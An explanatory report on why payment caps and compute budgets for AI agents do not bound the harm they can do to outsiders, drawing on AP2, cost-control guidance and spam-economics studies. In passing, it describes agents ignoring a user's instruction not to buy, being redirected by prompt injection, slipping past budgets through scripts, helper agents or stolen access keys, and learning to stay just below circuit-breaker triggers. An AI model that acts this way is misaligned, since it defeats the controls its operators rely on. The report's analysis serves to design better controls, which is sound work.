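# Harmful AI agent activity that spending limits do not catch

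## What a spending limit measures

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to take actions by itself, such as sending email, fetching web pages or running code. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and pays its bills. Operators increasingly give their agents a spending limit, which may cover what the agent buys, what it costs to run, or both. The limit is meant first to protect the operator's money. Some operators also hope it will contain an agent that has gone wrong, since an agent with little money seems unable to do much damage.

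### Agents, tools and runaways

A chatbot produces text and waits for a reply. In an example from *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026), a conventional chatbot suggests a shirt, while an agent can use the customer's account, contact other companies' services and complete the order. The agent does this through tools, which are ordinary software such as a mail program, a browser or a payment service. The AI model calls a tool by writing a short request. The surrounding program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes another request. This repeats until the model writes that the task is finished or something stops it, which may take three rounds or several hundred.

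A runaway agent is one that keeps acting in ways its operator did not intend or has stopped supervising, whether or not anyone meant harm. Some runaways are accidents, but engineers at Microsoft produced one on purpose to test TokenOps, their software for controlling agent costs. They gave a research agent real search results with text cut off and prices masked. The agent could not complete its task with these results, so it kept searching. In Luitel's example, the fault is a single step. A customer asks for a shirt under $30 and tells the agent not to buy it, but the agent places the order anyway.

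Other runaway agents do what their operators asked. Suppose a club secretary tells an agent to get as many replies as possible to an invitation, sets no other condition and goes on holiday. If the agent writes to every address it can find, and writes again each morning to everyone who has not answered, it is faithfully following a badly chosen goal.

The remaining case is deliberate misuse. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attacker who used an agent to choose targets and write code. Such an agent is under control while the attacker supervises each step, but becomes a runaway when the attacker leaves it to work alone. An outsider can also redirect an honest operator's agent by prompt injection, planting text in a web page or message that the model then treats as an instruction.

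### Payment caps

A spending limit restricts what an agent may buy through a card, a wallet or a payment mandate (a signed record of what the user has authorised). OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 for some of its US subscribers. At launch, the user still reviews the items and the total, selects a card and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within set spending limits, categories or time periods (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases*). The payments company Stripe gives agents a one-time card or token and lets the user approve each request to spend (Stripe, *Giving agents the ability to pay*).

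The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) shows in detail what information a payment cap uses. Google announced this open standard in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association. The alliance announced its work on agent payments on 28 April, according to PYMNTS. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* says the version Google released with the donation added support for purchases made while the user is away, such as buying limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale.

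AP2 uses two mandates for each purchase. According to Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, the Checkout Mandate records what the user wants to buy, and the Payment Mandate records how the user wants to pay. Each mandate starts as "open", when it is a set of conditions, and becomes "closed" once it refers to a specific order.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets for no more than $1,000. The agent drafts the open mandates, and a screen run by ordinary code rather than an AI model shows the conditions to the user, who signs them. The user can then leave. When tickets become available, the agent assembles an order, the seller signs it, and the agent signs closed mandates for that order with its own cryptographic key. The company that holds the user's card details compares the closed Payment Mandate with the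 user's conditions and releases a payment token only if they match. The seller makes the same comparison for the Checkout Mandate.

A closed Payment Mandate must name the payee, the amount, the payment instrument and the transaction. It may also carry an execution date and the times at which the mandate was created and expires. The user's conditions can restrict the same things: a range for the amount, a list of permitted payees or cards, a window of dates, a number of repeat purchases. For repeat purchases there is also a total budget. If the budget is B, the agent has already spent S, and the new request is for A, the payment may go ahead only when

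S + A ≤ B.

AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker and has conventional code perform the checks. According to the documentation, the worst-case impacts remain "strictly bounded" even if planted text leads an agent to choose a bad product. That claim is reasonable for purchases, provided every party carries out its checks. AP2 would also help with Luitel's shirt. A $30 cap alone would allow that order, but a seller following AP2 would require a Checkout Mandate, which a user who had said not to buy would not have signed.

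An AP2 mandate applies only when the agent tries to buy something. An email has no payee or amount, so the agent can send one without presenting a mandate. AP2 lets developers define new conditions, but these also apply to an order or a payment.

Payment caps also differ in how many of an agent's purchases they count together. Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, announced wallets for agents in August 2026. The wallets' controls apply to single payments and leave sequences of payments to higher-level software, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026). Under such a limit, ten $9 purchases may each pass where a single $90 purchase would fail.

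### Compute budgets

A compute budget is a limit on what an agent may spend on running its own AI model. The usual unit is the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Model providers charge one price for the tokens that a model reads and another for those it writes, and Microsoft gives the cost of a run, meaning one task from start to finish, as a sum over all the model calls in it:

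cost of a run = Σ (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price).

The number of calls depends on how many times the agent repeats its loop and how many helper agents it starts in parallel. A single call is cheap, so an expensive run may contain no call that looks wrong.

In *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing provider, advises its customers to set such budgets at three levels. A limit per cycle catches a single runaway loop, a limit per task catches the accumulated work on one request, and a limit per day catches sustained heavy use across many requests. AWS recommends checking the budget before each call instead of sending an alert afterwards. The system should slow the agent down as the total approaches the limit, and cut off a session whose reasoning exceeds its threshold. The controls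 should be outside the agent's loop, so that nobody can persuade the model to ignore them.

AWS also recommends capping the number of tool calls in a session. This resembles a rate limit, which caps how many actions an agent may take in a given time regardless of their cost, but AWS's reason is financial. Each call may incur a fee from the outside service as well as the cost of processing the data it returns. The guidance addresses cost overruns throughout and does not distinguish a tool call that sends an unwanted message from one that looks up the weather.

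Microsoft's engineers argue that a monthly compute cap cannot stop a runaway agent, because the total arrives after the run that overspent has ended. Cloud bills also lag. Amazon's activity log records a request to start a rented server or call a model within minutes, but the cost appears in billing data about a day later (InfoQ, 2026). Caps on card payments and model tokens can both miss a rented server, because the agent uses neither to keep it running and the charge goes to the operator's cloud account.

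A budget can also cover less than its operator thinks. The software company Docker applies its agent budget per session, so each new session starts with a fresh budget. At Microsoft, two agents working on the same run each counted only their own spending, so a $2 limit for the run let each agent spend $2. The engineers fixed this by having both agents record their spending in one shared ledger.

With the ledger in place, TokenOps handled the deliberately broken search task as intended. At about 80% of the budget, it switched the agent to a cheaper model and told it to answer from what it had. It then shortened the next reply and stopped the run at the limit. Across 27 trials in two other test settings, the software reduced the average cost of a run from $0.068 to $0.014 and raised the number of runs that finished within their cap from 18 to 26. These few trials are decent evidence that a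 well-placed compute budget controls compute spending. They did not measure effects on anyone else, and Microsoft's engineers acknowledge that a cost cap cannot even show whether the money bought a correct answer.

### One agent's day

Suppose the owner of a bicycle shop gives an agent a payment cap of $50 and a compute budget of $10 for the day. The agent fetches 500 web pages to compare prices, sends 40 emails inviting local clubs to an event, opens two free accounts with online services, posts one article on a public forum and buys a $12 repair manual.

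The compute figures below are illustrative. They assume prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, with 5,000 input and 200 output tokens for each page, and 2,000 input and 300 output tokens for each email. They also assume that opening an account or buying the manual takes ten model calls, each with 3,000 input and 100 output tokens, and that the article takes 10,000 input and 2,000 output tokens.

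| Step | Payment cap records | Compute budget records | Neither records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch 500 pages | Nothing | $6.00 in tokens | The work done by the websites' servers |
| Send 40 emails | Nothing | $0.28 in tokens | Who received them and whether they wanted them |
| Open two free accounts | Nothing | $0.14 in tokens | The free service that the providers supply |
| Post one article | Nothing | $0.04 in tokens | What the article says and about whom |
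| Buy one $12 manual | $12, the payee, the card and the time | $0.07 in tokens | Whether the owner needed the manual |

The agent spends $12 against the payment cap and $6.53 against the compute budget, so it finishes the day well inside both limits. Only one of the five steps appears in the payment record, and the compute record shows only what the model's reading and writing cost for each step. Sending the same 40 emails to 40 strangers who had asked the shop never to write again would produce the same 28-cent entry.

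Even that entry depends on how the agent does the work. The model could write a short script to fetch all 500 pages and pick out the prices, rather than reading each page itself. Writing the script costs a little under one cent, at 2,000 tokens read and 500 written. The day's compute total then falls from $6.53 to about $0.54, although the websites still serve 500 pages. Writing the script would cost the same if it fetched 50,000 pages. The total can also rise. AWS notes that every later call is billed again for whatever text the agent keeps in its working context, so an agent that kept all 500 pages could exhaust the $10 budget before sending any email.

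### Marginal cost and external cost

Marginal cost is what one more action costs the party taking it. Someone with an unlimited telephone plan may pay $30 a month, but the marginal cost of one more call is zero. The bicycle shop's marginal cost for the forty-first email is 0.7 cents under the assumptions above. The next page costs 1.2 cents if the model reads it and almost nothing if the script fetches it.

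External cost is the part of an action's cost that falls on someone other than the agent's operator. A driver who double-parks for five minutes to collect a parcel saves a short walk but delays each driver behind by five minutes. Their lost time is an external cost, and the driver who parked pays nothing for it. Similarly, the shop's emails take up the recipients' time, and its free accounts use storage and support that the providers pay for.

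The $12 manual is different because the seller set a price and accepted payment, which was meant to cover whatever the sale cost them. Nobody set a price for reading the shop's email or for appearing in its article. Both caps therefore measure what the operator pays, and external cost only to the extent that it rises and falls with that amount.

People disagree about how far limiting an agent's money limits the harm it does to others. Some argue that an agent needs computing power, paid services and goods to do anything seriously harmful, so a spending limit will sooner or later stop it. Others point to harm per dollar, the external cost an agent causes for each dollar its operator spends. They argue that for many actions this figure is so high that the harm occurs long before the agent reaches its limit.

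## The case that money limits reach most serious harm

### A model call behind every action

Those who expect spending limits to contain harmful agents start with the agent's running costs. An email may be free to send, but the agent has to run its model to write it, and somebody pays for that. If the compute budget is B and the cheapest action costs c in tokens, the number of actions N that the agent can take has a ceiling:

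N ≤ B / c.

At the bicycle shop's 0.7 cents per email, a $10 budget runs out after 1,428 emails. The limit works without anyone deciding which emails are harmful, so it also applies to misbehaviour that nobody foresaw.

Runaway agents often run up large bills. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a case from late 2025 in which two agents in a research system with no budget limit or stop condition kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed overruns from public reports by users and developers of agent software. A budget would have cut these runs short. But Khan selected the cases because they overspent, so they can't be used to estimate how many runaway agents spend little.

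An agent might try to escape its budget by starting helper agents. Ye and Tan prevent this with a conservation rule, under which the budgets an agent gives its helpers can't add up to more than its own. They also set separate limits on tokens, calls, web searches, time and outside costs, and the run ends when any one of them runs out. In their experiments, the helpers never broke the conservation rule. Khan found that when several helpers used one carelessly programmed spending counter at the same time, they overspent in all 30 trials, but they never overspent with any of three more carefully designed counters.

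The surrounding software has to do this counting, because models are poor judges of their own spending. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five leading agents to predict, as they worked, how much budget they still needed. Agents that were better at the tasks were only slightly better at the predictions, with a correlation of about 0.35.

The ceiling rises as c falls, and c can be very small. A single model call can request several tool calls, and the control software in *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) allows each task 100 model calls but 400 tool calls. A script lowers c much further, as with the shop's program that could fetch 50,000 pages for a cent's worth of tokens. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) examines more generally whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap programs that work at scale. Its test setting gives the agent a graphics processor as well as a metered allowance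 of model calls. A program that the agent builds to run on that processor need not use the allowance.

The argument fails outright when nobody pays by the token. Suppose the shop's owner runs an open model on a computer at home that draws 400 watts and writes 600 emails an hour. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs six cents an hour, or a hundredth of a cent per email, and no provider sends a bill that could trigger a cutoff. The computer's speed still limits the agent to 14,400 emails a day, but that is ten times what the $10 budget allowed. Under a flat monthly subscription, an extra email costs nothing. The provider may cap usage, but that cap is a rate limit unrelated to the operator's budget.

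A compute budget limits how many actions an agent can take if the agent rents its model by the token and makes a model call for each step. Many commercial agents work this way. An operator can deliberately avoid the limit by setting the agent up differently, and an agent that writes scripts can exceed it without anyone intending that, because a script can take many actions without further model calls.

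### What harm at scale has to buy

The second argument is that the payment cap makes it harder to deceive or pester people in large numbers. Besides text, this usually requires accounts that look genuine, web addresses, and servers that stay online after complaints, and most of these cost money.

Creating fake accounts in bulk usually costs money. Many platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account, so opening many accounts requires many numbers. Vendors with banks of SIM cards sell these verifications. A research team has tracked their prices for more than 500 platforms, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025). Over the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom. The researchers attribute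 the high prices in Japan and Australia to SIM card costs and photo ID rules, and think that expensive SIM cards probably suppress abuse.

At these prices, a $50 payment cap covers 10 verifications in Japan, 192 in the United States and 500 in the United Kingdom. Some will fail. When the researchers tried to open US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's service worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Even so, a few hundred accounts are enough for an influence campaign, according to Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study. He called the dependence on phone numbers a choke point, but also called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Jerusalem Post. A payment cap would hinder an agent that needed Japanese accounts but do little to stop one from using British accounts to write to people in other countries, on platforms that do not show where an account comes from.

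### Following spam to the bank

People who do harm for profit have to collect the money, and this can be a weak point. The best evidence comes from *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011), which traced spam email from the message to the seller's bank. Most spammers at the time worked on commission for an affiliate programme, a business that supplied the online shop, took the payments and arranged delivery. The spammers brought in customers and typically earned 30 to 50% of each sale.

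The team gathered nearly a billion web links advertised in spam between August and October 2010. Some came from outside feeds, including those of anti-spam companies, and others from captured spam-sending programs that the team ran itself. Automated browsers visited the domains behind 98% of the links, followed any redirects and saved the final page. Other software recorded where the servers were and who had registered each domain. The team then grouped similar pages and picked out the shops selling medicines, counterfeit software and imitation luxury goods. It used distinctive features in the pages' code to match these shops to 45 affiliate programmes, which used 69,002 domains.

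The researchers placed orders with the programmes to find out which banks handled their payments. They used a new prepaid Visa card for each order, and the card issuer gave them the transaction records, which identify the seller's bank. They attempted 120 orders. The seller's bank obtained authorisation for 76 and collected payment for 56, and 49 of the paid orders arrived. No programme received more than $277. The researchers limited their pharmacy orders to non-prescription products and their software orders to titles they were already licensed to use.

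One example in the study shows how many parties a sale involved. On 27 October 2010, a network of hijacked computers sent an advertisement for Viagra. The link led to a domain registered with a Russian company nine days earlier. A server in China directed the browser to a shop hosted in Brazil, and the payment page came from Turkey. The money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the goods arrived from India ten days later.

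Across all 76 authorised orders, the team found only 13 banks. Three of them handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Other parts of the business were also concentrated, with one company registering almost 40% of the domains, but the banks were harder to replace. A new domain cost less than a dollar when bought in bulk, and a thousand hijacked computers cost between $5 and about $200, depending on the region. Opening a merchant account, which a seller needs to accept cards, took days or weeks. The team kept ordering for another four months. Many programmes changed banks during that time, but the team found only one new bank.

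Levchenko and colleagues proposed that US card issuers refuse certain kinds of payment to the banks on such a list. Investigators could make a few test purchases and update the list faster than sellers could open new accounts.

### When the accounts closed

Card networks and brand owners soon began a related campaign, and some of the same researchers measured its effect. A brand owner would buy a counterfeit product and report the sale to Visa, which identified the seller's bank and could fine the bank if it failed to act. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) combined records of about 170 such complaints with their own test orders. They had attempted 676 orders from 40 affiliate programmes over two years, and 429 had gone through.

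Accounts that drew a complaint usually disappeared within a month. The researchers then looked at what happened to the next orders from the same programme, and compared this with what happened after accounts fell out of use without a complaint.

| Next orders from the programme | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
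| Never succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mainly drove sellers to another bank. Among pharmacies, 13% could no longer take payment at all after a complaint, compared with 18% otherwise. For software sellers the figures were 38% and 18%, but the 38% is based on only 16 accounts.

Moving was still expensive. Banks that accepted risky sellers commonly withheld 10% of revenue for three to six months, and a seller who lost an account could forfeit more than $1 million. Profits were already thin. In a comment on an article by the security news site Krebs on Security (2012), Stefan Savage, a member of both research teams, put the pharmacy programmes' net revenue at 10 to 20% of sales. A programme manager quoted by the site said Visa also began fining pharmacies $25,000 for every domain that offered certain brands.

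Persistence seems to have made the difference for software. One manufacturer pursued every new account, including those of shops selling other companies' products, and Savage said this nearly shut down the trade in pirated brand-name software. The pharmacies had more time to adapt. Some tried to screen out investigators by telephoning new customers or asking for photo ID, but this also drove away real buyers. Others replaced branded drugs with generic ones to give brand owners less ground for complaint. Over the study's last two months, close to 70% of pharmacy payments carried a false label for the type of goods. By 2016, McCoy (2016) said in a conference talk, the companies processing such payments were sharing blacklists of suspected investigators.

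Few sellers found a good substitute for cards. Savage reported that sales fell to about a tenth when programmes lost Visa and tried other payment methods, because American customers would not use them. Ransomware was an exception, because frightened victims will learn an unfamiliar way to pay.

This is strong evidence that control over payments can damage a harmful business, at least one that depends on cards. It has two limits as an argument for capping what agents spend. First, it applies only to people who want money. The club secretary's agent, which writes again every morning to people who have not replied, has no merchant account to close, and neither does someone who uses an agent to torment a former partner.

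Second, the spammers' weak point was their income, whereas a payment cap restricts what an agent pays out. Spammers had to buy domains and hijacked computers, but these were cheap and easy to replace. A $50 cap would have let them buy more than 50 domains. The study therefore supports action by banks and card networks against sellers much more than it supports a spending cap on the agent that sends the messages.

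### Prices that rise with behaviour

The third argument is that economic controls could tighten when an agent starts to act suspiciously, whereas an ordinary spending cap stays the same however the agent behaves. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose such controls for markets in which AI agents trade with one another. They are concerned that many limited agents working together could reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do any task that people routinely do, without anyone recognising it at once. They want safeguards in the market as well as in each agent.

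One of these safeguards is a set of circuit breakers, like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too fast. Software would monitor for warning signs, such as a jump in the number of transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or a burst of newly created tools. The lowest tier of response would automatically raise transaction costs for the fast-moving agents or their part of the market, or limit their rate of requests. The highest tier would pause all non-essential activity. A halt would trigger an analysis of the problem, and full operation would resume once the overseers had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

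A made-up price schedule (the proposal doesn't include one) shows why rising prices could work where a flat fee would not. Suppose each request to another agent costs a tenth of a cent for the first 100 in an hour, and the price doubles with every further hundred. An agent that makes 100 requests in an hour pays 10 cents, while one that makes 1,000 pays $102.30, compared with $1 at a flat tenth of a cent per request. A $50 payment cap would stop the faster agent after 895 requests, while the charge would barely affect the slower one.

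Tomašev and colleagues suggest other charges that depend on conduct. An agent that fills a shared database with repetitive material would pay more to add each entry, because the clutter makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone else. An agent would also put down a deposit before taking on a high-stakes task, and would lose the deposit if an independent overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently.

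*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, considers giving agents their own currency. Operators might exchange ordinary money for it, under supervision, to give their agents a budget for computing or for actions in the outside world. The paper also explores giving every user the same starting amount, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power and access to data. The equal allowance is meant to be fair, but it could also help limit misuse. It would bind even operators who don't want to restrain their agents, whereas those operators could raise an ordinary payment cap they had set themselves.

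*Virtual Agent Economies* also proposes tiered oversight. AI overseers would enforce simple rules and flag anomalies. A second automated layer could temporarily freeze an account or transaction while it gathered evidence, and people would decide the hardest cases. The paper calls for automatic containment because agents may act too quickly for people to step in. It cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs are thought to have set off a sudden collapse in US share prices.

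These designs have not been tested, and agents may not respond to prices as the designs assume. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 agents in charge of a simulated town and increased tourist demand twelvefold. Business revenue rose to 4.62 times its earlier level, but wages barely changed and the agents changed the price of only 0.3% of menu items. The experiment tested how agents set prices, so it offers little direct evidence of how they react to fees. If agents ignore fees, a rising charge would stop an agent only when its money ran out. Agents that do respond to fees might learn to stay just below the level that sets off the circuit breaker. Tomašev and colleagues expect this and recommend triggers that change and stay hidden from the agents.

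A more basic difficulty is that money limits only work on actions that pass through the market. A charge on dealings between agents does not apply when an agent emails a stranger or posts on a public forum. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes separating the market from the open internet and controlling every channel out of it, including outside messages. The paper acknowledges that this would make agents less useful, since their value comes largely from being able to affect the outside world. *Virtual Agent Economies* predicts that agents will end up in an economy with few such barriers unless people deliberately build them, which no single company or government can do alone.

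Until such barriers exist, raising transaction costs will not slow an agent whose actions are free. The rate limits and pauses in the same proposal could slow it if the service it uses applies them, but they restrict actions directly, regardless of how much money the agent has.

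## The case that harm and spending come apart

### How much harm fits under a cap

A spending cap of B allows at most B / c actions that cost the operator c each. Those who doubt that a cap contains harm bring in one more quantity, the external cost h of each action. The total harm H that an agent can do within its budget then has a ceiling too:

H ≤ B × h / c.

The fraction h / c is the harm per dollar. The operator chooses B, but the ceiling on harm depends just as much on c and h, which the operator may never have estimated. If c falls by 90% while B and h stay the same, the spending cap permits ten times the harm. As c approaches zero, the ceiling rises without limit, and only things other than money, such as the speed of its computer, limit the agent.

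A payment cap does not limit actions that are not purchases. An agent that sends 10,000 emails makes no payments, so it uses none of the cap.

Suppose an agent with a compute budget of $5 a day does nothing but send unwanted messages. Each message costs 0.3 cents in tokens and takes 30 seconds of its reader's time, which we assume is worth $20 an hour. The token cost is realistic, since *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating a phishing email at 0.2 to 0.4 cents. The reading time and hourly value are round numbers. Under these assumptions, each message takes up 16.7 cents' worth of its reader's time, so every dollar the operator spends on tokens uses up about $56 worth of other people's time.

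| Assumed cost of one message | Messages that $5 buys | Readers' time lost | Daily budget that keeps the loss to $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 50 | $8 | 60 cents |
| 0.7 cents (the bicycle shop's figure) | 714 | $119 | 4.2 cents |
| 0.3 cents | about 1,670 | $278 | 1.8 cents |

At 10 cents a message, the $5 budget is a fair safeguard. At 0.3 cents, the operator would have to cut the budget to about 2 cents a day to keep the loss to $1, and the agent could do almost nothing useful with that. Reading a single web page cost the bicycle shop's agent 1.2 cents. An agent that runs out of budget halfway through a task also wastes the money already spent on it. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) reports complaints from users who lost much of their token allowance to incomplete replies. Useful and unwanted messages cost the same to write, so any budget large enough for useful messages also allows unwanted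 ones.

The figures are worse for the open model running on a home computer. In a day it would use $1.44 of electricity and send 14,400 emails, which would cost their readers $2,400 on the same assumptions.

The formula estimates the most harm an agent could do, not the harm to expect. Most agents with $5 to spend will use it on what their operators want, and messages that recipients welcome do no significant harm to others. A $5 cap is still a hundred times safer than a $500 cap. The argument is only that the maximum can be far above any harm the operator would knowingly accept.

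Purchases can also harm outsiders. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the "externality of action", using the example of an agent that orders supplies for a business. A wrong order affects the vendor, a rival supplier and, if the item matters for safety, the workers who rely on it. The book treats expected harm as the product of four factors: the probability of failure, the exposure, the agent's authority to act, and how far an error spreads before someone notices. The amount spent is not one of them. In the example, the agent places forty orders before anyone looks. A payment cap could have stopped most of them, but it would have applied equally to safe and dangerous parts at the same price.

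### Five ways past the meter

An action may cost its operator little for any of several reasons, and the reason affects who could put a price on it. The five categories of reasons below are this report's own, and an action can fit more than one.

Many actions, such as sending an email, posting on a forum or commenting on a planning application, are free by custom. The effort involved used to limit how often people did them, and AI removes much of that effort. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or other credible sources linked a surge in demand for a public service to AI. For example, some German social courts attributed a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims.

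Courts have long had a few litigants who file many meritless claims. Each claim is lawful, but together they can overwhelm a court, and Schmitz and colleagues think the effort of filing has kept such people rare. They also point out that requests can become longer and more complex, not just more numerous. In the formula, h then rises even if the number of actions stays the same. But the 84 cases can't show that AI caused the surges, and in almost all of them people used AI to write the text and handled the rest themselves. The cases are good evidence that easier writing can strain a free service, but they provide little evidence about runaway agents.

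Sometimes the operator has already paid, as with a flat subscription or a model run on a home computer. A payment cap may have allowed that purchase months earlier as an ordinary expense.

In other cases the provider pays. Companies give strangers free accounts because some will become customers or look at advertisements. *The Economics of Spam* (Conversable Economist, 2012) quotes a passage in which Yahoo's mail service averaged 2.5 million sign-ups a day in 2011. Yahoo closed a quarter of the new accounts immediately because of suspicious sign-up patterns, such as a series of numbered names, and another quarter within a week because of the mail they sent. Yahoo paid for the accounts and for the staff and software that policed them.

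The victim may pay for the resources an attacker uses. Criminals have long infected other people's computers with malicious software and used them to send spam. The largest such network on record, Rustock, included over a million machines and could send 30 billion messages a day. The owners of those machines paid for the electricity and the internet connection. Similarly, an AI agent could find a company's access key in a public file and use it to run its model on that company's account. That spending would not appear in the agent's own compute budget.

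The last way an agent can do harm within a spending limit depends on the harm an act does (h) rather than its cost (c). One cheap act can do lasting damage, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a charity's membership records or publishes the address of someone in hiding. Because the agent acts only once, a limit on the number of actions would have to be zero to prevent the harm. A budget too small to pay for that act would also be too small to pay for anything else.

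### What spam cost its senders

Spam is the best-measured example of an activity that costs its senders little and other people a lot. The main studies date from 2008 to 2012, so their prices and response rates do not describe email today, but they show what happened when sending cost almost nothing.

Sending spam costs far less than sending paper mail. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) cites estimates that an advertiser paid $250 to $1,000 to produce and deliver a thousand letters. Anecdotal reports put the price of sending spam at just under $80 per million emails. For $5, then, an advertiser could send between 5 and 20 letters, or more than 60,000 emails. A mailing makes money as long as the chance of a sale, multiplied by the profit on a sale, exceeds the cost of one message. When that cost is close to zero, almost any response rate is profitable, and the sender earns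 most by writing to everyone.

The researchers wanted to know the actual response rate. Only the sellers knew it, so the team secretly joined a spam operation. The operation, called Storm, was a three-layer network of infected computers. A few master servers issued orders, worker machines sent the spam, and proxies passed messages between the two. Storm's software made any infected computer a proxy if outsiders could reach it over the internet. The team infected eight of its own machines, which became proxies, and altered the orders that passed through them. In those orders, the team replaced links to Storm's online pharmacy with links to a copy it had built.

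The workers would have sent the same number of messages anyway, through other proxies, so the study added no spam. Visitors to the copied shop could fill a basket but got an error page at checkout. The team counted each attempt to check out as a sale, although it could not know whether the visitor would have paid. It excluded visits by automated programs, which made most of the requests to its sites. The pharmacy campaign ran from 21 March to 15 April 2008.

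| Stage | Number | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that workers were told to send | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Messages that a mail server accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 0.000008% |

The 28 baskets came to $2,731.88. At the going rate, sending the messages would have cost more than $25,000, about ten times what they brought in, and a spammer working on commission would have kept only around half of the sales. Yet Storm kept sending them. Kanich and colleagues concluded that the people who ran the network were probably also selling the drugs, and so did not pay anyone to send the messages. The pharmacy campaign used the same address lists as the messages Storm sent to infect new machines, which only the network's owners had reason to send.

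On that reading, Storm's owners had two ways to avoid a spending limit. They had already paid for the software, which the team guessed cost as much as two or three good programmers, and they ran it on their victims' machines. The network also replaced the machines it lost. In two other campaigns, the team swapped Storm's malicious program for a harmless one, and 541 people ran it. The team estimated that the whole network could gain between 3,500 and 8,500 machines a day this way.

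The eight proxies handled only about 1.5% of Storm's workers. Scaled up to all of Storm, the pharmacy sales came to about $7,000 a day, or roughly $3.5 million a year if the campaign never paused. That estimate is rough because it is based on only 28 sales, and the team warned other researchers not to apply its response rates elsewhere. The message count is much more reliable. Storm tried to send more than 12 million emails for each attempted purchase.

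### What it cost everyone else

*Spamalytics* measured what spammers earned, but not what their messages cost other people. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. They also estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised had worldwide revenue of about $200 million. Other people therefore lost around $100 for every dollar the spam trade took in, not counting losses outside the United States.

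This figure divides harm by revenue, while the formula divides it by what the operator spends. A business that survives normally spends less than it takes in, so the harm per dollar of spending was probably above $100. The figure is also an average, which differs from the harm added by each extra message because much of the cost was anti-spam technology that companies would have needed even if they had received slightly less spam.

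The largest part of the estimate, readers' time, is also the weakest. Rao and Reiley assumed that each spam message took five seconds to deal with and valued that time at $25 an hour, for a total of $14 billion a year. The economist Joshua Gans objected, in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), that one second was closer to the truth, which would cut the figure to $2.8 billion. He also doubted the technology costs, because some of that money was income for security companies. Even at one second per message and with no technology costs, Americans lost $14 for each dollar of spam revenue.

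The same disagreement affects the estimate for the agent with the $5 budget. If each message took five seconds of a reader's time, valued at $25 an hour, the daily loss would be $58 instead of $278. At one second, it would be $12. Thirty seconds is reasonable for a plausible personal message that the reader has to think about, but too long for an obvious advertisement. An agent that writes well may therefore do more harm per dollar than a crude spammer, even though it pays more for each message.

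### Why filters did what prices did not

Senders' costs did little to limit the volume of spam. Kanich and colleagues cite an estimate that spammers were sending over 120 billion messages a day by 2008. Email remained usable because most of those messages never reached a reader.

In the Storm study, about three quarters of the pharmacy messages failed before any mail server accepted them. Some addresses did not exist, and many servers refused mail from machines on a shared blacklist. Of the workers that reported back on their deliveries, 81% appeared on one such list at some point. Most were on it before the team saw them receive any orders, and the typical newcomer was listed within an hour and a half.

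Filters then sorted the mail that servers had accepted. The team had added its own test accounts to Storm's address lists to measure how many pharmacy messages reached an inbox. About one in 14,600 did at Gmail, about one in 58,000 at Yahoo, and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' own department let through one in 760. These rates come from one campaign over a few weeks and aren't enough to rank the services. They also can't be typical of all email in 2008. If every provider had filtered as strictly as Gmail, more than four in ten of the people who got a message in their inbox would have had to click on it to produce 10,522 visits. Most of the visitors must have had weaker filters, and the study found many smaller mail domains that seemed to have no effective filter.

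A spam filter can reduce the harm without changing what the sender spends. At $80 per million, sending one email cost less than a hundredth of a cent. If only one in 14,600 reached a Gmail inbox, each delivered email cost about $1.17, more than a paper letter. For the agent with the $5 budget, a filter that strict would reduce the expected loss from $278 a day to about 2 cents, even though the agent would still spend the full $5.

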